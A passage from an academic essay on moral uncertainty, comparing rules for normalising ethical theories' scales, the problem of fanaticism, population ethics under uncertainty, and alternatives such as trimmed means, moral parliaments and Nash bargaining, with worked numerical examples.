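But this assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by adding up the differences along each axis, as on a grid of streets, the nearest point uses the median, and we get the mean absolute deviation rule. If we count only the largest difference, the nearest point uses the midpoint between the maximum and the minimum, and we get the range rule. So the argument rules out max-mean and mean-min but allows the range rule, which Sophie's case was meant to discredit. Straight-line distance has the advantage of treating all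 directions alike, though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that preferring it may be a matter of mathematical taste.

Their other argument borrows from voting power, which is the probability that a person's vote will decide an election if every way the others might vote is equally likely. Suppose we know nothing about how an agent's credence will be divided, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one theory. This can reverse the order of two options only if they were almost tied. The further apart the theory places the options, the larger the gap it can reverse. The probability of a reversal is therefore proportional to |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and making this probability equal for all theories gives the mean absolute difference rule.

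This treats every reversal as equally important, but a utilitarian cares much less about deciding whether someone gets a pinprick than about deciding whether a million people die. If we also count how much better the new choice is according to the theory, we multiply by |xᵢ − xⱼ| again. The expected gain is then proportional to the square of the gap, and the average squared gap over all pairs is exactly twice the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the gains to be measured on the same scale that the agent uses to choose. They prove that only variance normalisation then gives every theory equal influence.

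They tentatively prefer variance because it follows from the version of each argument they find most natural. It is also the only rule that both arguments can support, which is some evidence in its favour. But the voting argument also assumes that an option's chance of being available doesn't depend on which other options are available. Real options tend to come in groups. For example, someone who can lie to a murderer can usually also tell the truth or say nothing.

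### One decision or all decisions

A narrow rule normalises the theories separately for each decision, using only the options available in that decision, while a broad rule uses a single scale for every decision the agent might face.

Narrow rules have a serious weakness when there are only two options. All six rules then make the gap between the options equal for every theory, so the agent chooses whichever option has more credence behind it. In the lottery winner's case, the gap is 990 points on the impartial view and 20 on the family view, so the scale factor is 49.5. That is above the reversal point of 33, so the rule favours the family, in which the winner has 60% credence. A narrow rule therefore ignores the stakes when there are two options, although sensitivity to stakes was one of the main reasons for maximising expected choiceworthiness.

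Narrow rules can also produce cycles, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show with three theories:

| | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Between A and B, the agent chooses B, because R and T, with a combined credence of 0.7, favour it. Between B and C, the agent chooses C, which R and S favour. Between C and A, the agent chooses A, which S and T favour. When all three options are available, A, B and C have expected scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so the agent chooses C. Removing B, which the agent was not going to choose, changes the choice from C to A.

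Sepielli makes similar objections to Lockhart's rule, which is narrow. The rule makes the ranking of two options depend on which other options are available, it can compare the same theories inconsistently, and it can recommend a course of action that is worse than another according to every theory. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson extends a related objection about sequences of choices to variance normalisation.

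MacAskill and Ord defend a broad rule in the paper on statistical methods, but they tentatively prefer a narrow one in their book with Bykvist. In the book, they argue that inconsistent comparisons do no harm if there is no true comparison between the theories to get wrong. They also cite recent work arguing that nobody can exploit an agent merely because its choices form a cycle across different sets of options. Their main practical reason is that people can at least estimate how an option compares with the others in front of them, while almost nobody could say how it compares with every option they might ever have.

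Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that broad rules are harder to use, but say they are trying to state which choices are correct, not to provide a usable procedure. Their view seems better on this point. A lie can be trivial on utilitarianism and grave on Kantianism, and a method for weighing theories should be able to take that into account, which only a broad rule can do.

### How should we count options?

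Variance depends on how many options we count, and it's often unclear where one option ends and another begins. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54, so neither needs rescaling. Now suppose there are two ways of doing D, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, and the difference doesn't matter on either theory. If we count these as separate options, the variance becomes 59.2 for theory 1 and about 66.2 for theory 2, so we have to shrink theory 2's scores relative to theory 1's. For an agent with 39% credence in theory 1, D had the higher expected score before the split, at 13.42 against 13.12 for A, but A's is slightly higher afterwards, so the agent's choice changes.

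MacAskill and colleagues solve this with a probability measure, which gives each option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. If A, B, C and D each have a size of 1/4, the two versions of D can each have a size of 1/8. The variances, weighted by size, are still 54.

A measure also lets the variance rule handle some theories with no best or worst option. On total utilitarianism, we can always improve a world by adding another happy person, so the range is infinite. The variance can still be finite if extreme options have small enough probabilities. For example, it is finite if an option becomes a fifth as probable each time its value doubles, but infinite if the option becomes only a third as probable, even though the mean is still finite. We could instead cap the range at the best future we think feasible, but the whole scale would then depend on that cap.

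Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest basing the measure on the agent's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities the agent would assign to options before having any evidence. If we used the agent's current beliefs instead, the scale would change whenever the agent learned something about its future choices. The agent might then knowingly choose an option that it would later regret merely because the scale had changed.

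Using a prior makes the scale stable, but it doesn't settle which scale two agents with different priors should use. Some philosophers think rationality determines a unique prior, or at least narrows the possibilities. On the alternative view, an agent's prior is just a fact about its psychology. Two people could then have the same credences in the theories and know the same facts, yet reach different decisions because they once had different expectations about what they might be able to do.

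### Duplicates and irrelevant details

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compares five of them in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He applies them to an agent's policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation. His results favour the simplest rule:

| | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Variance | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
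| Treats a theory and its mirror image alike | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores duplicate options | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ignores irrelevant distinctions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Adding a duplicate can change the mean and the spread of the scores, but not the highest or lowest score. A probability measure removes this problem, as it does with the two versions of D.

The problem of irrelevant distinctions is harder to see. Suppose only one choice matters according to a theory, and the theory scores the two available actions 0 and 1. There are two policies, and the standard deviation of their scores is 0.5. Now suppose that before choosing, the agent is equally likely to see a faraway star look a little red or a little blue. There are now four policies, because the agent could act differently in each case. Their expected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the standard deviation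 falls to about 0.35. With 100 equally likely colours, it would fall to 0.05. The variance rule would then multiply the theory's scores by ten times as much as it would without the star, though the star's colour doesn't matter on any theory. A theory on which only some other choice matters, made without looking at the star, would get no such increase.

Armstrong considers this a big worry because it means we can't analyse a decision by setting aside details that don't matter under any theory. It is less of a worry for the broad rule that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, which averages the variance within each decision over the decisions the agent might face. Dividing one decision into 100 equally likely copies leaves that average unchanged, but the agent needs a way of dividing its life into separate decisions to use the rule.

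Despite these results, Armstrong has doubts about the range rule. He is unsure why the worst possible outcome should affect the scale, and he suspects that this could leave an agent open to extortion. He finds max-mean the most appealing, since it measures the difference between acting at random and acting as well as possible. A commenter argues for variance on practical grounds, since an agent usually can't list all its possible policies but can estimate their variance from a sample.

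In a later post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong replaces the random policy with a random dictator: a theory is chosen by lot, and the agent follows the policy it ranks highest. This baseline doesn't depend on how we count options. A commenter asks what happens if we normalise before we know how large the universe is. Suppose it contains either 1 or 1,000,000 units of resources, with equal probability. On one theory, value is proportional to the amount of resources. On another, it depends only on the share of resources that goes to that theory's goals. Under the range rule, we divide the first theory's scores by about 500,000 and the second's by 1. If the universe turns out to be small, an agent with 99% credence in the first theory should then follow the second, because almost all of the first theory's scale came from the possibility of a large universe.

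### Fixing the value of a dollar

Another commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes using a reference point instead of a measure of spread, by giving one dollar the same value on every theory. This is attractive because the scale would depend on the kinds of choice an agent actually makes rather than on remote possibilities such as utopia or the worst conceivable world.

The commenter doubted the proposal from the start because some theories may have almost no use for money, and fixing the value of a dollar would give their other concerns enormous weight. Fixing the value of a mixed basket of resources instead, such as a small share of everything the agent owns, would reduce this problem. The proposal also uses only the value of the next dollar, which may be a poor guide to what matters on a theory overall. The commenter replied that most real decisions involve small changes,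 so a scale based on small changes isn't absurd.

The commenter rejected the proposal for moral uncertainty because of a further difficulty, which is that a theory could lose all its funding with no change in the agent's credence in it. Suppose the value of spending money on a theory's goals is the logarithm of the amount spent. When the agent is spending $100, an extra dollar is worth about 1/100, so we have to multiply the theory's scores by 100 to make the dollar worth 1. If the agent cuts spending to $50, an extra dollar is worth about 1/50, so we multiply by only 50. Spending less on the theory therefore reduces its weight, which is a reason to spend even less, until it gets nothing.

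### What would the scale mean?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible aims for a statistical rule: to discover how theories truly compare, to replace the true comparison with a fairer one for making decisions, or to supply a scale for theories that have no true comparison. They don't choose between these aims, but the case for equal say depends heavily on the choice.

MacAskill and colleagues argue persuasively against the first. Suppose the only options are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with the same humans plus 800 animals. A utilitarian who values only humans might score these 0, 100 and 100. One who values each animal half as much as a human would then score them 0, 100 and 500. The range rule divides the second set of scores by five, so the 100 humans are worth only 20. Someone who started to care about animals would have to conclude that people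 matter a fifth as much as before, or about 22% as much under the variance rule. A more natural conclusion is that people matter as much as before and that animals matter too.

Losing values creates the opposite problem. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Meursault, who gradually stops valuing art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. He would naturally say that less and less is at stake. But a statistical rule rescales whatever he still values to keep the overall spread the same, so his own happiness counts for more and more until he stops valuing it, and then the stakes suddenly drop to zero.

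They also describe Ursula, who used to think that a wrongful act was ten times as bad as a wrongful omission, and now thinks the two are equally bad. She may have decided that omissions are worse than she had thought, and so might be horrified by all the people she has failed to save. Or she may have decided that acts are less bad than she had thought, and so might blame killers less. These two possible new views rank all options and gambles the same way, so no rule based on the spread of scores can tell them apart.

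### Do theories deserve equal say?

The second aim is to treat theories fairly even when we know how they truly compare, as we sometimes do with people. If one person has far stronger preferences than everyone else, we might limit their influence over a group decision because it would be unfair to let them always get their way. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If little is at stake according to a theory, we should represent it that way.

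The parallel with factual uncertainty supports this objection. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a cold or meningitis should worry more about meningitis because it is more dangerous, and shouldn't rescale the outcomes to give both diagnoses equal influence over the treatment. If moral uncertainty works like factual uncertainty, as the main argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness assumes, we shouldn't rescale moral theories when we know how they truly compare. Rescaling might prevent a very improbable theory with enormous stakes from controlling every decision, but that concern is a reason to doubt expected value itself, and it applies to improbable facts as well.

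Equal say is easier to defend when theories have no true comparison, because giving them equal influence then discards no information about the stakes. The defense also doesn't require theories to have a right to be heard. The reason for equal say is that an arbitrary choice of unit shouldn't regularly lead an agent to do things that are terrible according to a theory they are very confident in. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the variance rule only for this purpose.

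Most agents will have credence in some theories they can compare and others they can't. Suppose someone can compare the humans-only and animal-inclusive forms of utilitarianism, which belong to what Tarsney calls a comparability class, but can't compare either with Kantian ethics. Normalising all three separately would again reduce the value of humans on the animal-inclusive view. MacAskill and colleagues instead keep the two utilitarian views on their common scale, calculate the variance of all their scores together, and set it equal to the variance of the Kantian scores. The animal-inclusive view can then have more at stake than the humans-only view, while equalising variance still sets the scale between the utilitarian pair and Kantian ethics.

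## When does one theory swamp all the others?

If an agent does not rescale theories to give them equal influence, a theory it thinks very unlikely may determine everything it does. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical when a tiny credence can determine a choice because the stakes are enormous. The usual example is Nick Bostrom's Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises that if you hand over your wallet, he will use secret powers to give you any finite amount of value you name. However little you believe him, you can name an amount so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes the moral counterpart, a theory on which the stakes are so high that MEC requires an agent to obey it even at very low credence.

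A theory can swamp its rivals for three reasons. There may really be more at stake if it is true. The stakes may only look high because of the scale factor someone picked. Or the theory may give some acts infinite value, which outweighs any finite value. We often can't tell from a table of scores which reason applies.

### Average and total utilitarianism

In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If average happiness is now x, total happiness would rise from 6 billion x to 12 billion x, and the average would fall from x to x/2.

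Suppose we use these figures as the two theories' scores. This treats the theories as agreeing about one-person worlds, where the total and the average are the same. The policy gains 6 billion x on total utilitarianism and loses 0.5x on average utilitarianism. With a credence of p in the total view, MEC favours the policy when

p × 6,000,000,000 > (1 − p) × 0.5

This holds whenever p is more than about one in 12 billion. Hedden calculates that an agent would have to be over 99.9999999916% confident of average utilitarianism to reject the policy, and he thinks this requirement is crazy.

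We can instead treat the theories as agreeing about worlds of some other size. If everyone in a world of N people becomes one unit happier, the total rises by N and the average by 1, so we have to multiply the average view's scores by N to make the theories agree about such worlds.

| Size of world on which the theories agree | Credence in the total view above which the policy wins |
|---|---|
| 1 person | about 1 in 12 billion |
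| 6 billion people | 1/3 |
| 24 billion people | 2/3 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ people | all but about 1 part in 10⁹⁰ |

In the last row, average utilitarianism is as dominant as total utilitarianism is in the first. The middle rows repeat the elephant case exactly. The larger world is twice as good as the present one on the total view and half as good on the average view. If we give the two views equal credence, then whichever world we use as the unit, the other looks 25% better.

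Gustafsson thinks the one-person scale is implausible, but he finds any other exchange rate arbitrary and even less plausible. Hedden adds that, for a given fall in average happiness, the average view prevails at every rate when the population increase is small, and the total view prevails when it is large. The rate only determines how large the increase must be for the total view to prevail.

### What large populations do on any scale

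Changing the scale factor can reverse any one of these decisions, but MEC still follows the total view once the population is large enough. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show this by holding the credences and the scale fixed and letting the number of people grow. In their simplest case, we can add one person whose life is good but below average. Suppose n people have an average welfare of 50 and the new person would have 10. Adding them raises total welfare by 10 and lowers average welfare by 40/(n + 1). If we have only 1% credence in the total view and the rest in the average view, and we scale the theories to agree about one-person worlds, MEC favours adding the person once n exceeds 395. If we scale them to agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, n has to exceed about 4 × 10¹⁰².

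Greaves and Ord prove similar results for extinction and for settling other planets. On the total view, the stakes in both cases grow without limit as the possible future population grows, while on the main rival views any preference for the opposite choice stays below some limit. So for any fixed scale factor between the theories, the total view outweighs its rivals once the possible population is large enough. But a large enough scale factor in a rival's favor would reverse this for any given population, so the proof alone doesn't settle an actual decision.

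Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century, and the present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare. The present generation would lose 7 million lives' worth of welfare, and the expected gain to future people would be 700 million lives' worth. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so MEC favours the sacrifice if the agent has more than 1% credence in the total view. This assumes that existing people's welfare counts equally on both views. If it counted 1,000 times as much on the person-affecting view, the agent would need about 91% credence in the total view.

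The view that swamps the others is often a critical-level view other than the total view. On critical-level views, adding a person makes the world better only if their welfare is above some fixed level, and the stakes on all of these views grow with population. According to Greaves and Ord, an agent with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level α should act as though it had 50% credence in a view with critical level α/5. If the additional people's welfare would be below α/5, swamping instead leads MEC to oppose creating them.

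*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows, however, that the average view converges on a critical-level view when a choice leaves a sufficiently large background population unaffected. Suppose the background population is n people with average welfare a. Adding m people with welfare w changes the average by m(w − a)/(n + m), which is close to m(w − a)/n when n is much larger than m. Doubling the number of new people then roughly doubles the stakes on the average view, as it does on the total view. The ratio between the stakes on the two views therefore stops growing, and the scale factor matters again.

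### A lie that saves ten people

MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. He is 99% confident of utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying. If, on utilitarianism, saving the ten is worth 10 and the harm from the lie is worth −0.1, then lying scores 9.9 and doing nothing scores 0.

Suppose first that Doug's other theory is nearly absolutist, so that a lie is as bad as a million deaths. If a life has the same value on both theories, lying has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.9 − 0.01 × 999,990, or about −9,990, and Doug should let ten people die. If a lie is equally bad on both theories, we have to divide the near-absolutist scores by 10 million. Lying then has an expected value of about 9.8, and Doug should lie. A near-absolutist would trade lies against lives at the same rate in either case, so we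 can't tell from the scores whether honesty matters enormously on this theory or lives matter very little.

On full absolutism, no number of lives justifies a lie. If we represent this by giving the lie a value of minus infinity, no finite scale factor makes any difference, and any credence in absolutism above zero rules out lying. MacAskill and colleagues point out that we could again hold the lie fixed, giving it the same finite negative value on both theories. On absolutism, saving a life would then be worth so little that it could only break ties between acts involving equal numbers of lies. They find this comparison less natural, but suggest that Doug should have some credence in it. On their figures, he should lie if his credence in the version of utilitarianism that matches absolutism about lying is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

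This helps Doug with one theory, but infinite values cause a further problem. He should presumably also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. In general, any option might be infinitely good on some theory and infinitely bad on another. Its expected value is then undefined, as is the gain from switching in some infinite envelope cases. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this breaks MEC. They also reject the suggestion that Doug should give absolutism a credence of zero, because then no evidence could ever change his mind.

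Baker considers representing infinite values with surreal numbers, a number system that includes infinite quantities but keeps much of ordinary arithmetic. If ω is such a quantity, ω − ω is 0 and half of ω is less than ω, so an agent can compare options whose values would otherwise be undefined. But a billionth of ω is still larger than every finite number, so theories with infinite stakes still determine the agent's decisions, even when the agent gives them very little credence.

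### The firefighter robot

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are home. Under utilitarianism, it should go left, where it can expect to save two people. Under a deontological theory, which judges acts by duties, it has a strict obligation to the person in the right-hand room, who it can see is about to die.

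| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right, although it has 99% credence in the theory that favours going left. Szabo and colleagues think the public would lose trust in such a robot, since the credences in their example reflect how many of the people it serves support each theory.

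If we divide the deontological scores by 100, they become −100 and −10. The left room then has an expected choiceworthiness of −1.99 and the right room −2.08, so the robot goes left. Any divisor above about 91 also sends the robot left, and none of these divisors changes how the deontological theory ranks options or gambles.

Szabo and colleagues don't think we can normalise the difference away like this. They point to real prohibitions that are just as extreme, such as the ban on torture in international law, which holds whatever the consequences. But an absolute ban only shows how torture compares with other acts within one moral outlook, not how a breach of duty compares with a death on a rival theory. We would need that second comparison to justify a score of −10,000.

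### Trimmed means and medians

Szabo and colleagues give what they describe as the first formal definition of fanaticism. For a credence c between 0 and 1/2, a rule for combining theories is fanatical at level c if, for any theories and any options, we can add new theories with a combined credence of c or less that determine the ranking. The rule then ranks the options as it would if the new theories were the only ones, and differently from how it would without them.

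The definition requires a takeover to be possible for any theories and options because some takeovers are harmless. For example, if two theories with equal credence disagree symmetrically, a third with 1% credence can reasonably break the tie. A rule is Pascalian if it is fanatical at every level, however small. MEC is Pascalian because we can always give an added theory large enough gaps between its scores to outweigh its low credence. Maximin is also Pascalian because it ignores credences and picks the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest.

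They propose two alternatives, borrowed from statistical methods for handling outliers. The trimmed mean sorts the theories by the score they give an option, drops the lowest and highest, up to a fixed share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. With a 10% trim, the robot drops the deontological theory and goes left. The highest median picks the option with the best median score. An option's median score is the one for which at most half the agent's credence lies in theories that score the option higher and at most half in theories that score it lower. They prove that a trimmed mean is fanatical only at levels above the share it trims, and that the highest median isn't fanatical at any level below 1/2.

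Under the median rule, a theory with more than half the credence determines the choice alone, even if it only slightly favours an act that is monstrous on a theory with 49%. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a moderate trim as a compromise. But trimming creates an abrupt threshold. With a 10% trim, the deontological theory has no influence on the robot's choice at 10% credence and its full influence at 10.1%, when the robot goes back to the right-hand room.

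Neither rule solves the problem of units. Szabo and colleagues assume from the start that all theories share a scale, and their alternatives depend on this even more than MEC does. Suppose an agent has equal credence in three theories:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Option B | 4 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

The highest-median rule favours A. Adding 2 to both of theory 1's scores doesn't change that theory's verdicts. A's median is still 5, but B's scores become 6, 3 and 10, with a median of 6, so the rule now favours B. The change would not affect MEC's verdict. To use the median, we need to know how both the theories' zero points and their units compare.

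### Replies from decision theory

MacAskill and colleagues mainly respond that fanaticism also arises under factual uncertainty, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral theories too. Baker works through the main proposed solutions and doubts this.

If a theory puts a maximum on value, the mugger can't offer enough under that theory, but total utilitarianism has no maximum. An agent that adopts a theory on which value levels off must still include total utilitarianism in the sum unless it is certain that total utilitarianism is false.

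A second response is to be averse to risk. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's version, the agent gives unlikely gains less weight than their probability, for example by squaring the probability. A chance of 1 in 100,000 then counts as 1 in 10 billion, but a theory can offset this if its stakes are 100,000 times higher. Alternatively, the agent could round tiny probabilities down to zero. It would then see no difference between a guaranteed penny and a near-certain penny that comes with a tiny chance of doom.

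Baker takes more seriously a version in which the agent converts choiceworthiness into a bounded utility before averaging. His example has these scores:

| | Moderate theory (99.999%) | High-stakes theory (0.001%) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 |
| Option B | 5 | 1,000,000 |

MEC favours B, by about 15 to 10. But if the agent first replaces each score x with 100 × tanh(x/100), which stays close to x for small scores and levels off at 100, the result changes. The score of a million becomes 100, and A wins by 9.97 to about 5.

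The same levelling-off can hide important differences. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence, the other is worth 10,000 on a theory with 51%, and each is worth nothing on the other theory. Both scores convert to about 100, so the agent follows the 51% theory although ten times as much is at stake on the other. The conversion is also sensitive to units, so raising the stakes on a theory can make the agent stop following it. If we multiply the moderate theory's scores in the table by 1,000, they become 10,000 and 5,000, and both convert to almost exactly 100. The moderate theory's converted scores then barely differ, and the agent follows the high-stakes theory instead.

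Baker also asks how confident the agent should be that risk aversion is appropriate here. If the agent is unsure whether to follow MEC or the bounded rule, it faces the same conflict one level up, with far more at stake according to MEC. He leaves open the reply that an agent should follow the correct decision theory, whatever its doubts.

A third candidate, knowledge-first decision theory, lets an agent ignore possibilities it knows to be false. We may well know that the mugger is lying, but Baker argues that we don't know that absolutism is false, or that total utilitarianism is. Nor can we rule out every amplification of a theory, which is a version with the same verdicts and reasons but higher stakes. On the view MacAskill and colleagues defend, all theories share a universal scale, so each amplification is a separate theory. Since an amplification fits our moral judgements exactly as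 well as the original, it's hard to see what evidence could count against it.

Greaves and Ord think an agent can avoid trouble from exaggerated versions of a theory by having very low credence in them. This works only if credence falls faster than the stakes rise. Suppose the agent has credence 1/2 that a theory's scale factor is 2, 1/4 that it is 4, 1/8 that it is 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected scale factor, so the expected factor is infinite even though every version of the theory has finite stakes. If the credences are instead 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, the expected factor is only 3. So an agent who uses a universal scale has to answer the old question about units by deciding how quickly its credence should fall.

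Baker's last objection is to normalisation, including the variance rule. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski* whose main teaching is to take it easy. It seems clear that this person should put much more effort into helping the poor than into bowling, but normalisation gives the two views equal influence. A broad rule, which uses one scale for all decisions, can still treat some choices as more important than others on each view, but it can't reflect that more is at stake overall on Singer's.

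### Should high stakes win?

One of the main reasons for adopting MEC was that it is sensitive to stakes, so it can't be an objection that an unlikely theory sometimes wins. Greaves and Ord compare their results about population to home insurance, which people sensibly buy although the chance of a claim is well under 1%. They think an honest enquirer should have at least about 1% credence in total or critical-level views, given how many problems the alternatives have. They agree that the view that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should not guide our decisions however high its stakes, but our credence in that view should be much lower.

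Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with another result. The total view implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any world of flourishing people there is a better one in which a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. MEC implies something similar at any credence in the total view above zero, except that the lives must be slightly above the agent's combined critical level. Greaves and Ord say this looks much more like Pascal's mugging, and might justify changing MEC for extreme cases only. They also say it wouldn't be unreasonable to reject MEC altogether because of their results.

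Some philosophers accept fanaticism outright, including Hayden Wilkinson, who published a defence of it in 2022. One argument for it uses a series of small trades. It seems better for an agent to trade a guaranteed benefit of 1 for a 99% chance of 10, and better again to trade that for a 98.01% chance of 100. After 1,000 such trades, the agent has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of a benefit of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and it can keep trading until the chance is as small as we like. To avoid this, it has to refuse one of the trades, although each looks as good as the last, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

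The economist Tyler Cowen found a related dilemma within single theories, which the forum essay *Getting on a different train* explains. Suppose one option is better than another in every respect except total welfare, and we keep adding welfare to the worse one. Either it eventually becomes the better option, whatever else is wrong with it, or additional welfare comes to count for almost nothing. The essay suggests that appealing to moral uncertainty doesn't avoid the dilemma, because it also arises for methods of combining theories. A commenter replies that this is true of MEC with comparisons between theories, but that several other methods are not fanatical.

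These arguments make it hard to reject fanaticism for all cases, but they depend on a single scale of value. Each trade in the series offers ten times more of the same thing. The arguments don't support a theory whose stakes are high only because of the unit someone chose.

### Which cases are two-envelope errors?

We can test for the error by asking why we hold one thing fixed across the theories rather than another. Hedden's policy and the robot's deontological scores both fail this test, because we have no better reason to use a scale on which the unlikely theory prevails than one on which it doesn't. This removes the argument for following the unlikely theory, but it doesn't show that we should follow the likely one, because an argument for that would also need a scale.

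In other cases, the swamping argument holds. Suppose someone has 1% credence that a hen's pain matters as much as a similar human pain, and otherwise thinks it doesn't matter at all. They can spare either 1,000 hens or one human. If human pain matters for the same reason on both views, sparing the hens has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 human pains, so they should spare the hens. As with beauty in Clara's case, a hen's pain can't serve as a rival unit. Anyone who still thinks the human should come first has to object to expected value itself. They should then also put the human first in the case of a person who is certain that all pain matters equally but thinks there is only a 1% chance that hens feel any.

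Whether a theory with infinite values should swamp the others depends on where the infinity comes from. If lying is infinitely bad only because we held the value of a life fixed, Doug can question that choice. But some theories have infinite stakes on any reasonable scale. Under total utilitarianism, for example, a world with infinitely many equally happy people is infinitely good when measured in the happiness of any one of them.

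## Can an agent decide without comparing theories at all?

Several methods for acting under moral uncertainty never add one theory's scores to another's, so they don't need a scale factor. The same agent can reach very different decisions depending on which of these methods it uses.

### Five methods on one table

Suppose a donor has one grant that can't be divided. It can pay for malaria nets, a campaign against hen cages, or rabies vaccines for dogs, which also protect people. The donor has some credence in each of three theories, and each column uses one theory's own unit.

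| | Humans-only utilitarianism (0.4) | Animal-inclusive utilitarianism (0.3) | Animal rights view (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hen campaign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rabies vaccines | 7 | 8 | 9 |

MEC favours the vaccines if we treat the three units as equal, the nets if we multiply the humans-only scores by 100, and the hens if we multiply the rights view's scores by 100.

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following whichever theory has the most credence. The donor should buy nets.

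My Favourite Option is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. The hen campaign comes first on two theories with a combined credence of 0.6, so under this rule the donor should fund it.

The Borda count, which comes from a voting method, gives an option one point on each theory for every available option ranked below it and subtracts one for every option ranked above it. These points are then weighted by credence in the theory. The nets get 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, the hens get 0.4 and the vaccines get 0, so the hens win. But suppose an art gallery also applies and ranks third on the humans-only theory and last on the other two. The nets and the hens now get 0.6 each and the vaccines get 1. Under this rule, the donor should switch from hens to vaccines because of an application that is worse than the vaccines on every theory.

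In a moral parliament, which Tomasik preferred to averaging, each theory holds seats in proportion to the agent's credence in it. With 100 seats and a simple majority vote, the hens win by 60 to 40. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord have suggested instead that an option's chance of winning should equal its share of the votes. This gives the delegates a reason to make a deal. Without a deal, there is a 40% chance of nets and a 60% chance of hens, which is worth 4 on the humans-only theory and 6 on each of the others. The vaccines are worth 7, 8 and 9 on the three theories, so every delegate should agree to vote for them.

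Nash bargaining makes the deal precise. We specify a disagreement point, which is what happens if the theories' imagined representatives can't agree, and work out how much each representative gains from an option compared with that point. Among the options that leave no representative worse off than the disagreement point, we choose the one with the highest product of gains. If the disagreement point is the lottery between nets and hens, the vaccines have a product of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. We choose the vaccines because each of the other two options makes at least one representative worse off.

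The donor's beliefs stay the same, yet every option ranks first under some method. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* makes a similar point about charitable spending, and suggests that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of ethical theory.

### What replaces the scale factor?

If we multiply the rights view's scores by 100, its gain from the vaccines rises from 3 to 300 and the product rises from 18 to 1,800. The product for any other option also rises a hundredfold, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to a theory's scores doesn't change the ranking either, because it raises the option and the disagreement point equally. The envelope reversal therefore can't arise. In the elephant case, neither option is better than a coin toss on both theories, whether we use human units or elephant units.

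This immunity is an assumption of the method. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions, one of which is that rescaling a bargainer's scores makes no difference.

The result does depend on the disagreement point. People who fail to agree usually know what will happen next, but there is no fact about what moral theories would do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, list several candidates, including doing nothing, letting a randomly chosen theory decide, and a point at which each theory gets its lowest available score. They describe Abdullah, a grant-maker with four applications:

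| | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the two theories equal credence and the disagreement point is the lowest score on each theory. Without the rat experiments, that point is 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease has gains of 5 and 9, and their product, 45, is the highest. With the rat experiments, the point is −50 and 0. Eradication now has a product of 65 × 9 = 585, but the cash has 60 × 10 = 600, so Abdullah should fund the cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out options that are worse than some alternative on one theory and no better on any other, which would exclude the rat experiments. This fixes the example, but someone still has to choose the disagreement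 point. If our donor's grant will go to the hens unless all the representatives agree otherwise, two of the three will refuse any change.

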